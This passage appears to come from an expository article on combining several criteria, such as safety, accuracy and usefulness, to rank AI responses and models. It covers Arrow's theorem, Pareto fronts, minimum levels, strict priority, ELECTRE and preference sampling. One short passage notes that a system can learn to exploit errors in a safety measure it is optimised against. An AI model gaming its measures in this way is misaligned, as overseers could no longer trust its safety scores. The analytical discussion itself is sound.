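Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains Sen's further finding that knowing the size of differences within each criterion isn't enough. A reviewer may know that R1's safety lead over R3 is twice its safety lead over R2. If she can't say how a point of safety compares with a point of accuracy, the impossibility remains. It lapses once she can compare differences across criteria. Each criterion can then have its own zero point $\beta_k$, but all must share the same unit $\alpha > 0$, and the comparison of A and B becomes

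$$\sum_k w_k(\alpha a_k + \beta_k) - \sum_k w_k(\alpha b_k + \beta_k) = \alpha \sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)$$

Changing a criterion's zero point shifts both outputs' scores by the same amount, and changing the shared unit only rescales the difference between them, so the same output still ranks higher. Other kinds of comparison across criteria permit other ranking rules.

| What the reviewer can compare across criteria | A rule this permits | First among R1 to R5, with equal weights |
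|---|---|---|
| Differences | Weighted sum | R1, R2 and R3 tie |
| Levels, such as "less safe than it is accurate" | Highest minimum score | R4 |
| Percentage changes, with no negative scores | Product of the scores | R1, R2 and R3 tie |

Changing a criterion's unit multiplies every output's product by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. R1 has three times R3's safety score, half its accuracy score and two-thirds of its usefulness score. Since 3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1, the two tie. The rule needs scales with a true zero, such as a count of correct statements. A reviewer's mark out of 10 may not have one.

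### Kuhn versus Arrow

Philosophers of science debate whether such comparisons are possible. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories, because scientists can reasonably weight the criteria differently. Okasha points out that Kuhn's problem is that there are too many acceptable algorithms, whereas Arrow's theorem, applied to criteria instead of voters, implies that there are none.

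Okasha avoids Arrow's result in the same way as Sen. His main example is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying two criteria: the probability of a theory before the evidence and the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Suppose theory A has values of 0.6 and 0.1, and theory B has 0.3 and 0.3. B ranks higher, with a product of 0.09 to A's 0.06. If A's second value rises to 0.2, A ranks higher, with 0.12 to B's 0.09, although each criterion still puts the theories in the same order as before. The rule avoids Arrow's result because it uses the actual probabilities and not only the order of the theories on each criterion.

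Okasha admits that it is hard to justify saying that a difference in simplicity exceeds a difference in accuracy. He replies that numbers on an absolute scale, such as probabilities or counts of parameters, can always be compared as numbers. This answers Arrow's impossibility theorem but does little to help a reviewer choose weights. A model's rates of unsafe and inaccurate answers are both percentages, and 3% is more than 2%, but an unsafe answer may be a hundred times worse than an inaccurate one. Okasha concludes that avoiding Arrow's result brings back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose one.

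The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that the required comparisons are rarely available in science. Okasha (2015) replied in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that he had claimed only that they are sometimes available.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that Arrow's impossibility theorem does not apply to choosing between theories. The theorem assumes universal domain, which Morreau rejects because some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. If one theory is simpler than another, no new data will change that. Morreau built a toy model of science with seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. Universal domain would require an overall ranking for each of more than two billion combinations of simplicity and fit rankings, but at most 511 of those combinations can occur.

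Okasha accepts that the condition is too strong when a criterion is fixed in this way, but notes that impossibility results often still hold for smaller sets of rankings. John Weymark found that an acceptable rule exists for two criteria without ties when one of them is fixed. But among any three theories, a single criterion alone determines the order of at least one pair.

A result in Morreau's own paper matters more for ranking AI outputs. A rule is *neutral* if it gives the same verdict on any two pairs that the criteria order in the same way. Morreau proves that a neutral rule that respects unanimous criteria must have a dictator if every possible pattern of rankings of three items occurs somewhere in its domain. In his toy model, twelve theories were enough to produce every pattern. A reviewer who applies one rule to thousands of prompts will probably meet most of the patterns too, even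 if some criteria, such as length, are fixed for each response.

The five responses show why a neutral rule needs more than rankings. R1 beats both R2 and R5 on safety and usefulness but loses to both on accuracy. A neutral rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same result for both pairs, even though R1 trails R2 by six points in accuracy and R5 by only one.

### Grades instead of points

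Grades such as "good" and "fair" are a compromise between rankings and numerical scores. Boyer-Kassem proposes that scientists grade theories on a scale shared by all criteria, and *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests something similar. Shared grades let us compare levels across criteria, which is enough to avoid Arrow's result, but they don't justify adding up points. Someone who converts "excellent" to 10, "very good" to 7 and "good" to 5 has invented the distances between the grades, and one mistaken grade always changes the total.

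Boyer-Kassem recommends *Majority Judgment*, which compares median grades. In his example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets "good", "bad" and "very good". Both medians are "good", and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its other two grades are closer together. Doubling the weight of simplicity makes Copernicus's theory the winner, so Majority Judgment still requires a choice of weights. R4 still loses under this method, because its median is 5 and R1, R2 and R3 each have a median of 6.

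### Is incomparability only ignorance of the weights?

A reviewer who can't rank R1 and R3 may believe that correct weights exist but that she doesn't know them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue in *The case for comparability* that there is always an answer, because the logic of words like "better" guarantees that if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is better or they are equally good. They compare this with the transitivity of "better than", a rule that people apply even to invented words. People who are told that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred conclude that John is "glofer" than Fred.

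Dorr and colleagues' claim doesn't undermine Pareto ranking, even if it is true, because it doesn't cover technical definitions like dominance. They make the same exception for logicians who call one statement "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second. That definition leaves many pairs of statements unranked.

Some of Dorr and colleagues' arguments rely on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) contests those arguments. The principle needs care because, in the medicines question, its ranking of R3 and R4 depends on what "good" means. If a good response must score at least 5 on everything, R4 is good and R3 isn't. If it must total at least 16, R3 is good and R4 isn't. Dorr and colleagues require "good" and "better" to keep the same meaning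 throughout, so they can answer that each standard has its own sense of "better". But the reviewer still has to decide which sense she is using.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and that things on a par are still comparable. Her Chaining Argument, applied to the medicines question, starts with a response scoring (1, 1, 1), which is clearly worse than R1, and improves it one point at a time until it matches R3. If no single small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, R1 and R3 must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague, so the argument resembles the ancient paradox that if removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, a single grain must be a heap. Under Pareto dominance, Chang's premise about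 small improvements is false, because R1 dominates (3, 3, 6) but is incomparable with (3, 4, 6). Her argument therefore has to be about overall value.

We can model uncertainty about the weights by giving each response a range of possible scores. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, R1 and R3 can each score anywhere from 3 to 9. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity, so overlapping ranges are not evidence that two responses are on a par.

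Parity also affects how a reviewer should define dominance. Two answers can be on a par even on a single criterion, such as usefulness, if they are useful in different ways. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that the resulting judgements can then form a cycle if dominance requires an output only to be "not worse" on the remaining criteria. Dominance should instead require the output to be "at least as good" on them.

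The explanations call for different actions. If the reviewer just doesn't know the right weights, she can ask patients and pharmacists how much usefulness they would give up for safety, or check whether R1 stays ahead under many plausible weights. If R1 and R3 are on a par, that research may reveal what people prefer without showing that either response is better. The hospital can still adopt weights, but it should present them as its policy, not as an estimate of the correct ones.

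## Can minimum levels or priorities replace weights?

A reviewer who can't say how much usefulness makes up for a lost point of safety may still be sure that a safety score of 3 is too low, or that safety comes first. Minimum levels, strict priority, outranking and target sets turn such judgements into a choice. They avoid some problems of weighted sums, but each requires the reviewer to set a cut-off or an order of importance, and they often still involve weights in a less obvious form.

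### Minimum levels

A *minimum level* is the lowest score a reviewer will accept on a criterion, however high the output's other scores are. Laws and company safety frameworks also use minimum levels. If the minimum is 4 on every criterion, R1 fails on accuracy, R3 on safety, and R2 and R5 on usefulness. This leaves only R4, which no weighted sum selects.

When several outputs pass, the reviewer needs a second step, such as picking the one that scores highest on a remaining criterion. Any output on the Pareto front can win this way if the reviewer sets the minimums to its own scores on all the other criteria. For example, R4 scores 5 on both safety and accuracy. With those scores as minimums, R2 and R4 pass, and R4 wins because it is more useful. This works because any output that passed and scored higher on the remaining criterion would dominate the chosen one.

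*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for AI systems. The system first removes every action that breaks a constraint relevant to the situation, then uses preferences to choose among the rest. Helpfulness, fluency and style can usually be preferences, while privacy, consent, honesty and severe safety risks may need to be constraints. One argument for this is that a measure of quality often becomes unreliable once a system optimises for it. In a weighted sum, an inflated helpfulness score can outweigh the danger of an answer, whereas a safety constraint would still exclude that answer. However, a system can also learn to exploit errors in the safety measure.

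Minimum levels can rule out every response. None of the five responses scores 6 on every criterion, so a reviewer who required a 6 on each would need a fallback, such as telling the user to ask a pharmacist. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* therefore includes non-answers among the system's options.

### Limits on averages

Developers often apply a minimum to a model's average score instead of to each response. Suppose a policy must average at least 5 for safety and should otherwise be as useful as possible. The best policy sends R3 two-thirds of the time and R1 one-third of the time, which gives averages of 5 for safety and 8 for usefulness. Two-thirds of the responses then score 3 for safety. If every response had to score at least 5, the policy would always send R1.

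The limit on the average also brings back weights, since the reviewer's chosen minimum determines the weight. The same policy maximises a weighted sum in which a point of safety is worth half a point of usefulness, because R1 and R3 then tie at 10.5 and the other responses score less.

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies a minimum level while a model is writing. It draws on Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which people pursue one main goal and accept results that are good enough on the others. At each step, SITAlign considers ten likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished response would be after each. It then shifts the tokens' probabilities to favour helpfulness while aiming to keep expected harmlessness above a threshold. To do this, it uses a weighted sum and recalculates the weights at every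 step.

On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4 as judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness exceeded that of MOD, a method with fixed weights, by 22.3%. But MOD did better on harmlessness, so neither method dominates the other. Different weights might have brought MOD close to SITAlign's results.

A limit on a model's average harm score lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give each response a harm score and count anything above 0 as unsafe. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although half of its responses are unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average score was under the limit while nearly half of its responses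 were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer, but training with a penalty based only on the unsafe responses reduced their number.

The two kinds of penalty differ only in the order of two operations. With $C$ for the cost of a response and a limit of 0:

$$\text{Limit on each response: average of } \max(C, 0) \qquad \text{Limit on the average: } \max(\text{average of } C,\ 0)$$

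In the example with two responses, a limit on each response gives a penalty of 2.5, while a limit on the average gives 0. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) still uses the average, arguing that enforcing a limit on every possible response means optimising against the worst one, which makes training brittle. Peng and colleagues also consider a guarantee for every response extremely hard to achieve, and claim better safety only for nearly all prompts. This difficulty arises in training because a model has an enormous number of possible responses, but a reviewer with five finished responses can check each one.

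### Strict priority

*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, ranks outputs the way a dictionary orders words. The reviewer compares two outputs on the most important criterion and looks at the next criterion only if they tie. With safety first and accuracy second, the order is R1, R2, R4, R5, R3. This is the ranking by safety alone, except that accuracy breaks the tie between R4 and R5. R1 still ranks first despite its poor accuracy, and a response scoring (9.1, 0, 0) would rank above one scoring (9, 10, 10).

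On a scale with fixed steps, strict priority is equivalent to a weighted sum with very unequal weights. If the reviewer scores in whole points from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 give exactly the same order, because a one-point lead in safety is worth 121 and the largest possible lead in accuracy and usefulness together is worth only 120. R4 therefore can't come first under any order of priorities, because it is an unsupported output. If scores could differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight on safety would be large enough to guarantee the same order.

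*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving an instruction to shut down strict priority over whatever task an AI system is doing. It also warns that a robot that gave strict priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Giving safety strict priority when ranking answers about medicines creates the same problem, since every useful answer carries some risk and a refusal may carry slightly less.

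A natural repair is a *tolerance*, a difference in score too small to count. But if the reviewer applies it pair by pair, cycles can return. Suppose the tolerance for safety is 0.5, and responses A, B and C score 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 for safety and 3, 6 and 9 for accuracy. B beats A and C beats B on accuracy, because each pair differs by only 0.4 on safety. A beats C on safety, where they differ by 0.8, and this completes the cycle.

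The reviewer can avoid this by choosing the most accurate response among those within 0.5 of the highest safety score. This rule selects the response with a safety score of 8.6, but the result depends on which responses are available. Without the response that scores 9.0 for safety, the same rule selects the one that scores 8.2.

### Training with strict priority

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, use strict priority to train language models. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, puts harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness and needs no human labels:

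1. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each on both criteria.
2. Using these responses and scores, it writes a refined response and scores that too.
3. A filter discards the prompt unless the refined response beats all the others on both criteria. A second filter removes prompts whose scores vary too much or too little.
4. The remaining responses form pairs. In each pair, the more harmless response wins, and helpfulness decides if they tie. The total difference in scores must reach a set margin.
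5. The model trains on these pairs.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *SPA* (2025), the experiments used 300 or 400 training prompts and 500 test prompts for each dataset. GPT-4o assigned the scores below, which are out of 10.

| Model | Test prompts | Harmlessness, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeRLHF | 9.62, 9.90 | 5.23, 7.14 |
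| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 8.22, 8.85 | 6.09, 6.22 |
| Mistral-7B | SafeRLHF | 8.83, 9.76 | 7.53, 8.39 |
| Mistral-7B | WildGuard | 6.83, 7.27 | 7.15, 7.44 |

Both scores rose in every row. On a third dataset, HoneSet, honesty rose from 6.30 to 7.75 for Llama and from 5.81 to 7.18 for Mistral, and helpfulness rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues also trained four versions of Llama on pairs they chose by weighted scores, with 60% to 90% of the weight on harmlessness. On SafeRLHF, Self-Priority Alignment dominated all four. The most harmless of them matched its harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored 6.17 for helpfulness, against 7.14 for Self-Priority Alignment. These comparisons are noisy, since the version with 80% of the weight on harmlessness was the least harmless of the four.

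It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from strict priority. After the filter, the refined response is better than every other response on both criteria, so it dominates the other response in any pair. Priority affects the winner only in pairs of ordinary responses. The training method also gives more influence to pairs with a larger difference in total score. A pair scoring (9, 4) and (8, 5) has no influence because the totals are equal, although one response clearly wins under strict priority.

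The results also include a model that strict priority for harmlessness would favour over the main one. After ordinary fine-tuning on the winning responses, Llama scored 9.79 for harmlessness on WildGuard, well above the 8.85 in the table, but only 3.20 for helpfulness, so few developers would choose it. To compare their method with its rivals overall, Huang and colleagues use a weighted average in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness.

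### Outranking

The French operations researcher Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed ELECTRE in the 1960s, after a weighted sum had caused problems in a consultancy project. In its simplest version, output A *outranks* output B if it passes two tests. The *concordance test* requires enough of the total weight to be on criteria where A is at least as good as B. The *veto test* requires that B doesn't lead by too much on any criterion. If the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, the two tests are

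$$\sum_{k:\, a_k \ge b_k} w_k \ge s \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_k - a_k \le v_k \text{ for every } k$$

The reviewer chooses the concordance level $s$ and the largest permitted lead $v_k$. According to *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020), $s$ usually lies between 0.5 and 1 minus the smallest weight. With three equal weights and $s = 0.6$, A must be at least as good as B on two criteria. The table shows how the results for the five responses change as the reviewer permits larger leads.

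| Largest permitted lead | Pairs with one response outranking the other | Responses that no other outranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| 1 | 3 of 10 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| 2 to 5 | 7 of 10 | R1, R2, R3 |
| 6 or more | 10 of 10 | None |

With a permitted lead of 0, outranking reduces to Pareto dominance. With 6 or more, it reduces to majority voting, and the cycle among R1, R2 and R3 returns. Values in between give some control over how large a disadvantage must be to matter. The veto can also be stricter for safety than for the other criteria. If the permitted lead is 1 for safety and 6 for accuracy and usefulness, R3 can no longer outrank R1, and R1 is the only response that no other outranks.

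Later versions make the veto gradual. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) describes ELECTRE III, which gives each criterion a discordance $d$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it opposes the claim that A outranks B. The claim's credibility is the concordance $c$, multiplied by $(1-d)/(1-c)$ for each criterion whose discordance exceeds $c$. For the claim that R3 outranks R1, $c$ is 2/3. A discordance of 0.5 on safety would leave the credibility at 2/3, while 0.9 would reduce it to 0.2. The reviewer accepts the claim if its credibility reaches a cutting level, commonly between 0.5 and 1.

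ELECTRE still uses weights, but as votes. A weight of 0.5 for safety doesn't set how many points of usefulness a point of safety is worth. *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization* (2021) notes that decision-makers still find the weights hard to state. They also have to supply thresholds, so ELECTRE requires more numbers than a weighted sum.

### Target sets and random mixing

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, replace weights with a *target set*, a description of which combinations of win rates are acceptable. A win rate is the share of comparisons that an option wins on one criterion. They illustrate the idea with two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast, and two possible target sets:

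- a win rate of at least 0.4 on both comfort and speed
- a win rate of at least 0.3 on each, with the two adding up to at least 0.9.

Win rates of 0.4 and 0.4 satisfy only the first set, and 0.3 and 0.6 satisfy only the second.

Often no single option reaches the target against every rival, so Bhatia and colleagues allow random mixes. Let $\pi$ be a mix, $\pi'$ a rival mix, $P(\pi, \pi')$ the list of $\pi$'s win rates against $\pi'$, and $S$ the target set. The *Blackwell winner*, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mix whose greatest distance from the target set, over all rivals, is smallest:

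$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\pi'} \; \text{distance}\big(P(\pi, \pi'),\, S\big)$$

A suitable target set can reproduce any weighting of the criteria, but some target sets have a unique winner that is not the unique winner under any weighting.

Suppose the target in the medicines question is a win rate of at least 0.4 on every criterion, with distance measured by the largest shortfall. R1 has the highest safety score, so a mix can at best tie with R1 on safety, and it does so only when it also produces R1. A tie counts as half a win, so the mix's win rate against R1 on safety is half the probability it gives to R1. The same holds for R2 on accuracy and R3 on usefulness. These three win rates add up to at most 1/2, so the lowest is at most 1/6. Only the equal mix of R1, R2 and R3 reaches 1/6, which makes it the Blackwell winner.

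This mix averages 6 on each criterion, but every response in it scores 3 on at least one criterion, and it leaves out R4. Target sets therefore suit cases where people experience the average, but they give little protection to someone who receives a single response.

The user study by Bhatia and colleagues was closer to the first kind of case. They built five driving policies, A to E, for a simulated car on an empty road, a road with cones and a road with other cars. Fifty people compared every pair on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk, and gave an overall preference. Policy C, a cautious driver, won overall and under all nine weightings the researchers tried.

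They had fixed two target sets before collecting the data. One required a win rate of at least 0.4 on collision risk, with lower minimums on the other criteria. The other required at least 0.25 on every criterion and a combined 0.9 on aggressiveness and collision risk. Both of the resulting Blackwell winners were mixes of the five original policies, and 41 people then compared these mixes with the originals.

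The mix from the combined target beat policy C, with 66% of participants preferring it (p = 0.0298), but the mix from the collision-risk target lost, with 71% preferring policy C. This is weak evidence for Blackwell winners because success required only one of the two mixes to win, and doubling the p-value to allow for two attempts gives about 0.06. The successful mix also used policy E 65% of the time, and only 51% of participants preferred the mix to E alone.

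The simulated car drew a new policy from the mix every 18 steps, so an 80-step drive could combine up to five draws, and participants could see both cautious and fast driving in the same trip. A chatbot that picks one of R1, R2 and R3 at random shows its user only that response.

### Where to set the cut-off

The cut-off matters as much as the rule. In the table, the tolerance is the largest gap allowed from the safest response.

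| Rule | Cut-off | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Same minimum on every criterion | 3 or lower | All five |
| | Above 3, up to 5 | R4 |
| | Above 5 | None |
| Minimum for safety, then highest usefulness | 3 or lower | R3 |
| | Above 3, up to 9 | R1 |
| Safety first with a tolerance, then accuracy | Below 3 | R1 |
| | 3 or more | R2 |

Target sets are similarly sensitive. If the target is a win rate of 0.4 on safety alone, any mix with at least 80% of R1 meets it. Raising the target to 0.5 leaves only R1.

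A reviewer can at least base a threshold on evidence about what the scores mean. To set one for SITAlign, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* divided harmlessness scores from −36 to 0 into six bands and had GPT-4 judge responses from each. The paper chose −12 because GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring at or above it to be harmless. Higher thresholds improved harmlessness slightly and then made little difference, while helpfulness fell. This method is more informative than picking a round number, but whether it is acceptable for nearly one in ten passing responses to be harmful depends on what users are asking about.

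The cut-off also has to be set for the judge being used. *SPA* reports that Mistral-7B, after Self-Priority Alignment, scored 7.27 for harmlessness on WildGuard with GPT-4o as judge but 5.19 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a minimum average of 6, the model would pass only under GPT-4o.

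## What if hardly any output dominates another?

Weights, minimum levels and priorities matter most when dominance removes few outputs. As a reviewer adds criteria, the Pareto front tends to grow until it contains nearly every output, because each new criterion gives an output another chance to beat a rival that would otherwise dominate it.

### Why fronts grow

Suppose that the criteria are independent, so that an output's score on one gives no information about its score on another, and that there are no ties. The expected number of outputs on the front, for $n$ outputs and $k$ criteria, is then

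$$M(n,k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M(i,k-1)}{i}, \qquad M(n,1) = 1$$

The formula follows from two results in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009). If the outputs are listed from best to worst on the last criterion, only those above the $i$th output can dominate it, and one of them does if it also beats the $i$th output on the other $k-1$ criteria. So the $i$th output is on the full front exactly when it is on the front of the first $i$ outputs, judged by those $k-1$ criteria. That smaller front has $M(i,k-1)$ members on average, and each of the $i$ outputs is equally likely to be one of them. The $i$th output's chance of being on the full front is therefore $M(i,k-1)/i$, and adding up these chances for all the outputs gives the formula.

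| Independent criteria | Expected front among 20 outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 18.9 |

A longer list helps if the number of criteria stays the same, because a smaller share of the outputs is on the front. Among 1,000 outputs with three independent criteria, the expected front has about 29 members, or 3% of the list, compared with 36% for a list of 20.

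Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, calculated how many independent criteria it takes for dominance to disappear altogether. The threshold is about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of outputs, $n$, which is roughly 9 criteria for 20 outputs and 20 criteria for 1,000. With $k$ criteria, one given output dominates another with probability $1/2^k$. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of outputs, so the expected number of cases of dominance falls to about one when $2^k$ reaches $n^2$, and each further criterion halves it. Doubling the number of outputs raises the threshold by only two criteria, so a reviewer can't compensate for a long list of criteria by collecting more outputs.

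Real criteria are rarely independent. If two criteria always agree, a single output is best on both, and if they always disagree, every output is on the front. Criteria that partly agree should give smaller fronts than the formula predicts, and results from two studies of language models can be compared with that prediction. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025), a study from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, used results from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, two sets of tests that score models on characteristics such as privacy, fairness and robustness. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) compared models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six performance benchmarks and the carbon dioxide emitted in running each model.

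| Data | Models | Criteria | Expected front if independent | Actual front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | 21 | 6 | 17.2 | 11 |
| DecodingTrust | 8 | 8 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,148 | 7 | about 660 | 487 |

All three fronts are smaller than expected if the criteria were independent, but none is small enough to determine which option to choose. In DecodingTrust, Alpaca was the only dominated model. The TrustLLM figure also depends on averaging, because each of the six characteristics combines several narrower measures, 31 in total. When Steinle applied Pareto ranking to the narrower measures as well as to the characteristics, all 21 models remained on the front.

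### How scoring errors hide dominance

Part of a large front may be due to mistakes in scoring. Suppose that response A really is better than response B on all eight criteria, and that a judge gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A appears to dominate B only if all eight comparisons come out right, and the probability of that is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

So the judge misses the dominance more often than not. With three criteria, the probability would be 73%.

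Errors can also create false dominance, but less easily. If B is really better on one of the eight criteria, A appears to dominate it only when the judge gets that comparison wrong and the other seven right, which happens about 5% of the time. If B is better on two, the figure is about 0.5%. Independent errors therefore mostly enlarge the front. Halo effects shrink it, because they push all of a response's scores up or down together.

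Repeated scoring makes dominance much easier to detect. If three independent judges compare the responses on each criterion and the majority decides, each comparison is right 97.2% of the time, and the chance of finding the dominance rises from 43% to 80%. With five judges, it rises to 93%. The gain would be smaller if the judges tended to make the same mistakes, as AI judges built on similar models may well do.

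### Ignoring small differences

In DecodingTrust, one model stays on the Pareto front because of a small lead. The table shows four of the eight models. Higher scores are better on every criterion, so a high toxicity score means little toxic output. All the models date from 2023, so the scores are useful for comparing ranking methods but not for judging current systems.

| Criterion | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | RedPajama |
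|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 97.6 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 51.0 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 44.8 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar input | 75.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 54.2 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 55.5 | 81.3 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 48.2 | 27.5 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 100.0 |

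Llama-2 doesn't dominate RedPajama, because RedPajama leads by 3.0 points on robustness to misleading examples. RedPajama ties on fairness and trails on everything else, including by 62 points on toxicity.

A reviewer could deal with this by setting a tolerance $t$. The reviewer then removes output B if B leads output A by no more than $t$ on any criterion and A leads B by more than $t$ on at least one. This resembles the veto test in ELECTRE, without the weighted vote.

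| Tolerance | Models left on the front |
|---|---|
| 0 | Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Falcon, MPT, RedPajama |
| 5 | Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Falcon |
| 10 | Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |

A defensible tolerance is based on how much scores vary when the same output is scored again, or on the smallest difference that would affect a user. Wanting a shorter list is not a good enough reason. In the medicines question, a tolerance of 1 removes only R5, which now loses to R1 as well. A tolerance of 2 also removes R4, the only response without a serious weakness, because R4's lead over R1 in accuracy is exactly 2 points. The tolerance can differ between criteria, and a reviewer might reasonably set it at zero for safety.

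Tolerances can also remove too many outputs. With a tolerance of 5, three invented outputs scoring (54, 54, 50), (46, 58, 54) and (50, 50, 58) would all be removed. The first removes the second, the second removes the third, and the third removes the first, because each leads the next by 8 points on one criterion and trails by 4 on the other two. Rounding every score to the nearest 5 before checking for dominance avoids such cycles, because the ordinary definition of dominance then applies to the rounded scores. But rounding can separate scores that are close together. For example, Llama-2's 55.5 becomes 55 and RedPajama's 58.5 becomes 60, so RedPajama would keep its lead.

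### Sampling the weights

Steinle's own remedy is to stop looking for one correct set of weights and try a great many. His model is a hiring panel in which each member recommends the candidate who best fits that member's priorities, and the candidate with the most recommendations gets the job. The method, *preference sampling*, has three steps:

1. Draw a random set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.
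2. Calculate every model's weighted sum, and give one win to the model with the highest.
3. Repeat many times and report each model's share of the wins.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one adjustable number for each criterion. If all the numbers are 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Raising one number shifts the draws towards that criterion, and raising all of them together concentrates the draws around the average weights. A user can therefore enter both a preference and how confident they are in it.

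With all the numbers at 1, Llama-2 won 56.3% of the draws in DecodingTrust. In TrustLLM, five models shared almost all the wins.

| Model | Share of wins in TrustLLM |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.2% |
| Mixtral | 13.1% |
| Open-Assistant | 9.8% |

This is much easier to use than a front of 11. A model's share is the proportion of the sampled weights under which it comes first. It is the probability that the model is best only if the distribution of weights describes what users want. Changing the distribution can change the leader. When Steinle raised the number for one characteristic in TrustLLM from 1 to 2, which increases its average weight from 17% to 29%, Llama-2 replaced GPT-4 as the leader, with 44.0% of the wins. He considers this sensitivity an advantage over plain averaging, which doesn't account for the user's priorities. But for a user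 without firm priorities, the leader depends on a setting that may have seemed like a technical detail.

Counting only first places also discards a lot of information. Baidu's model Ernie came second in TrustLLM when Steinle averaged the scores, but it won 0.0% of the draws. He acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often finish a close second. The shares also depend on which models are on the list, because similar models split the wins between them. Steinle suspects that GPT-4 has a smaller share in DecodingTrust partly because GPT-3.5 wins under some of the weights that would otherwise favour GPT-4. The problem of new entrants therefore also arises in a method that uses the full scores. A benchmark could avoid both problems by letting users choose their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses this kind of design.

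### Can sampling recover the whole front?

After as many as 100 million draws, only 5 of the 11 models on TrustLLM's front and 4 of the 7 on DecodingTrust's had won. Steinle finds this surprising because he expects the set of winners to converge on the whole front as the number of draws increases. He concludes that the front is a poor test of trustworthiness, since it includes many models that no user would rank first.

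Vicuna is a counterexample to this expectation. A service that sent 70% of requests to Llama-2 and 30% to GPT-3.5 would have higher average scores than Vicuna on all eight criteria. The smallest gap would be in adversarial robustness, where the service would average 52.7 and Vicuna scores 52.2. Vicuna is therefore an unsupported output, like R4, and no draw will select it.

The other six models on the DecodingTrust front can each win, but some need very particular weights. RedPajama comes first if fairness has a weight of 0.6, robustness to misleading examples has 0.4 and everything else has 0, and even then it beats MPT by only 0.08 points. Random draws almost never land close enough to such weights. So some of the models that never won would need an odd set of priorities, which is a fair reason to drop them. Others can't win under any weighted sum, which may reflect a limitation of weighted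 sums more than a weakness in the models.

The difference matters for Steinle's conclusion. In the medicines question, sampling with all the Dirichlet numbers at 1 would give R1, R2 and R3 a third of the wins each and R4 none. Yet R4 is the response that a reviewer would choose if she required a score of at least 4 on every criterion. A model that never wins under any weights may still be the first choice of a user who thinks in minimum levels. (Vicuna is a weaker case than R4, because its toxicity score is only 28.)

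### Comparing results across many prompts

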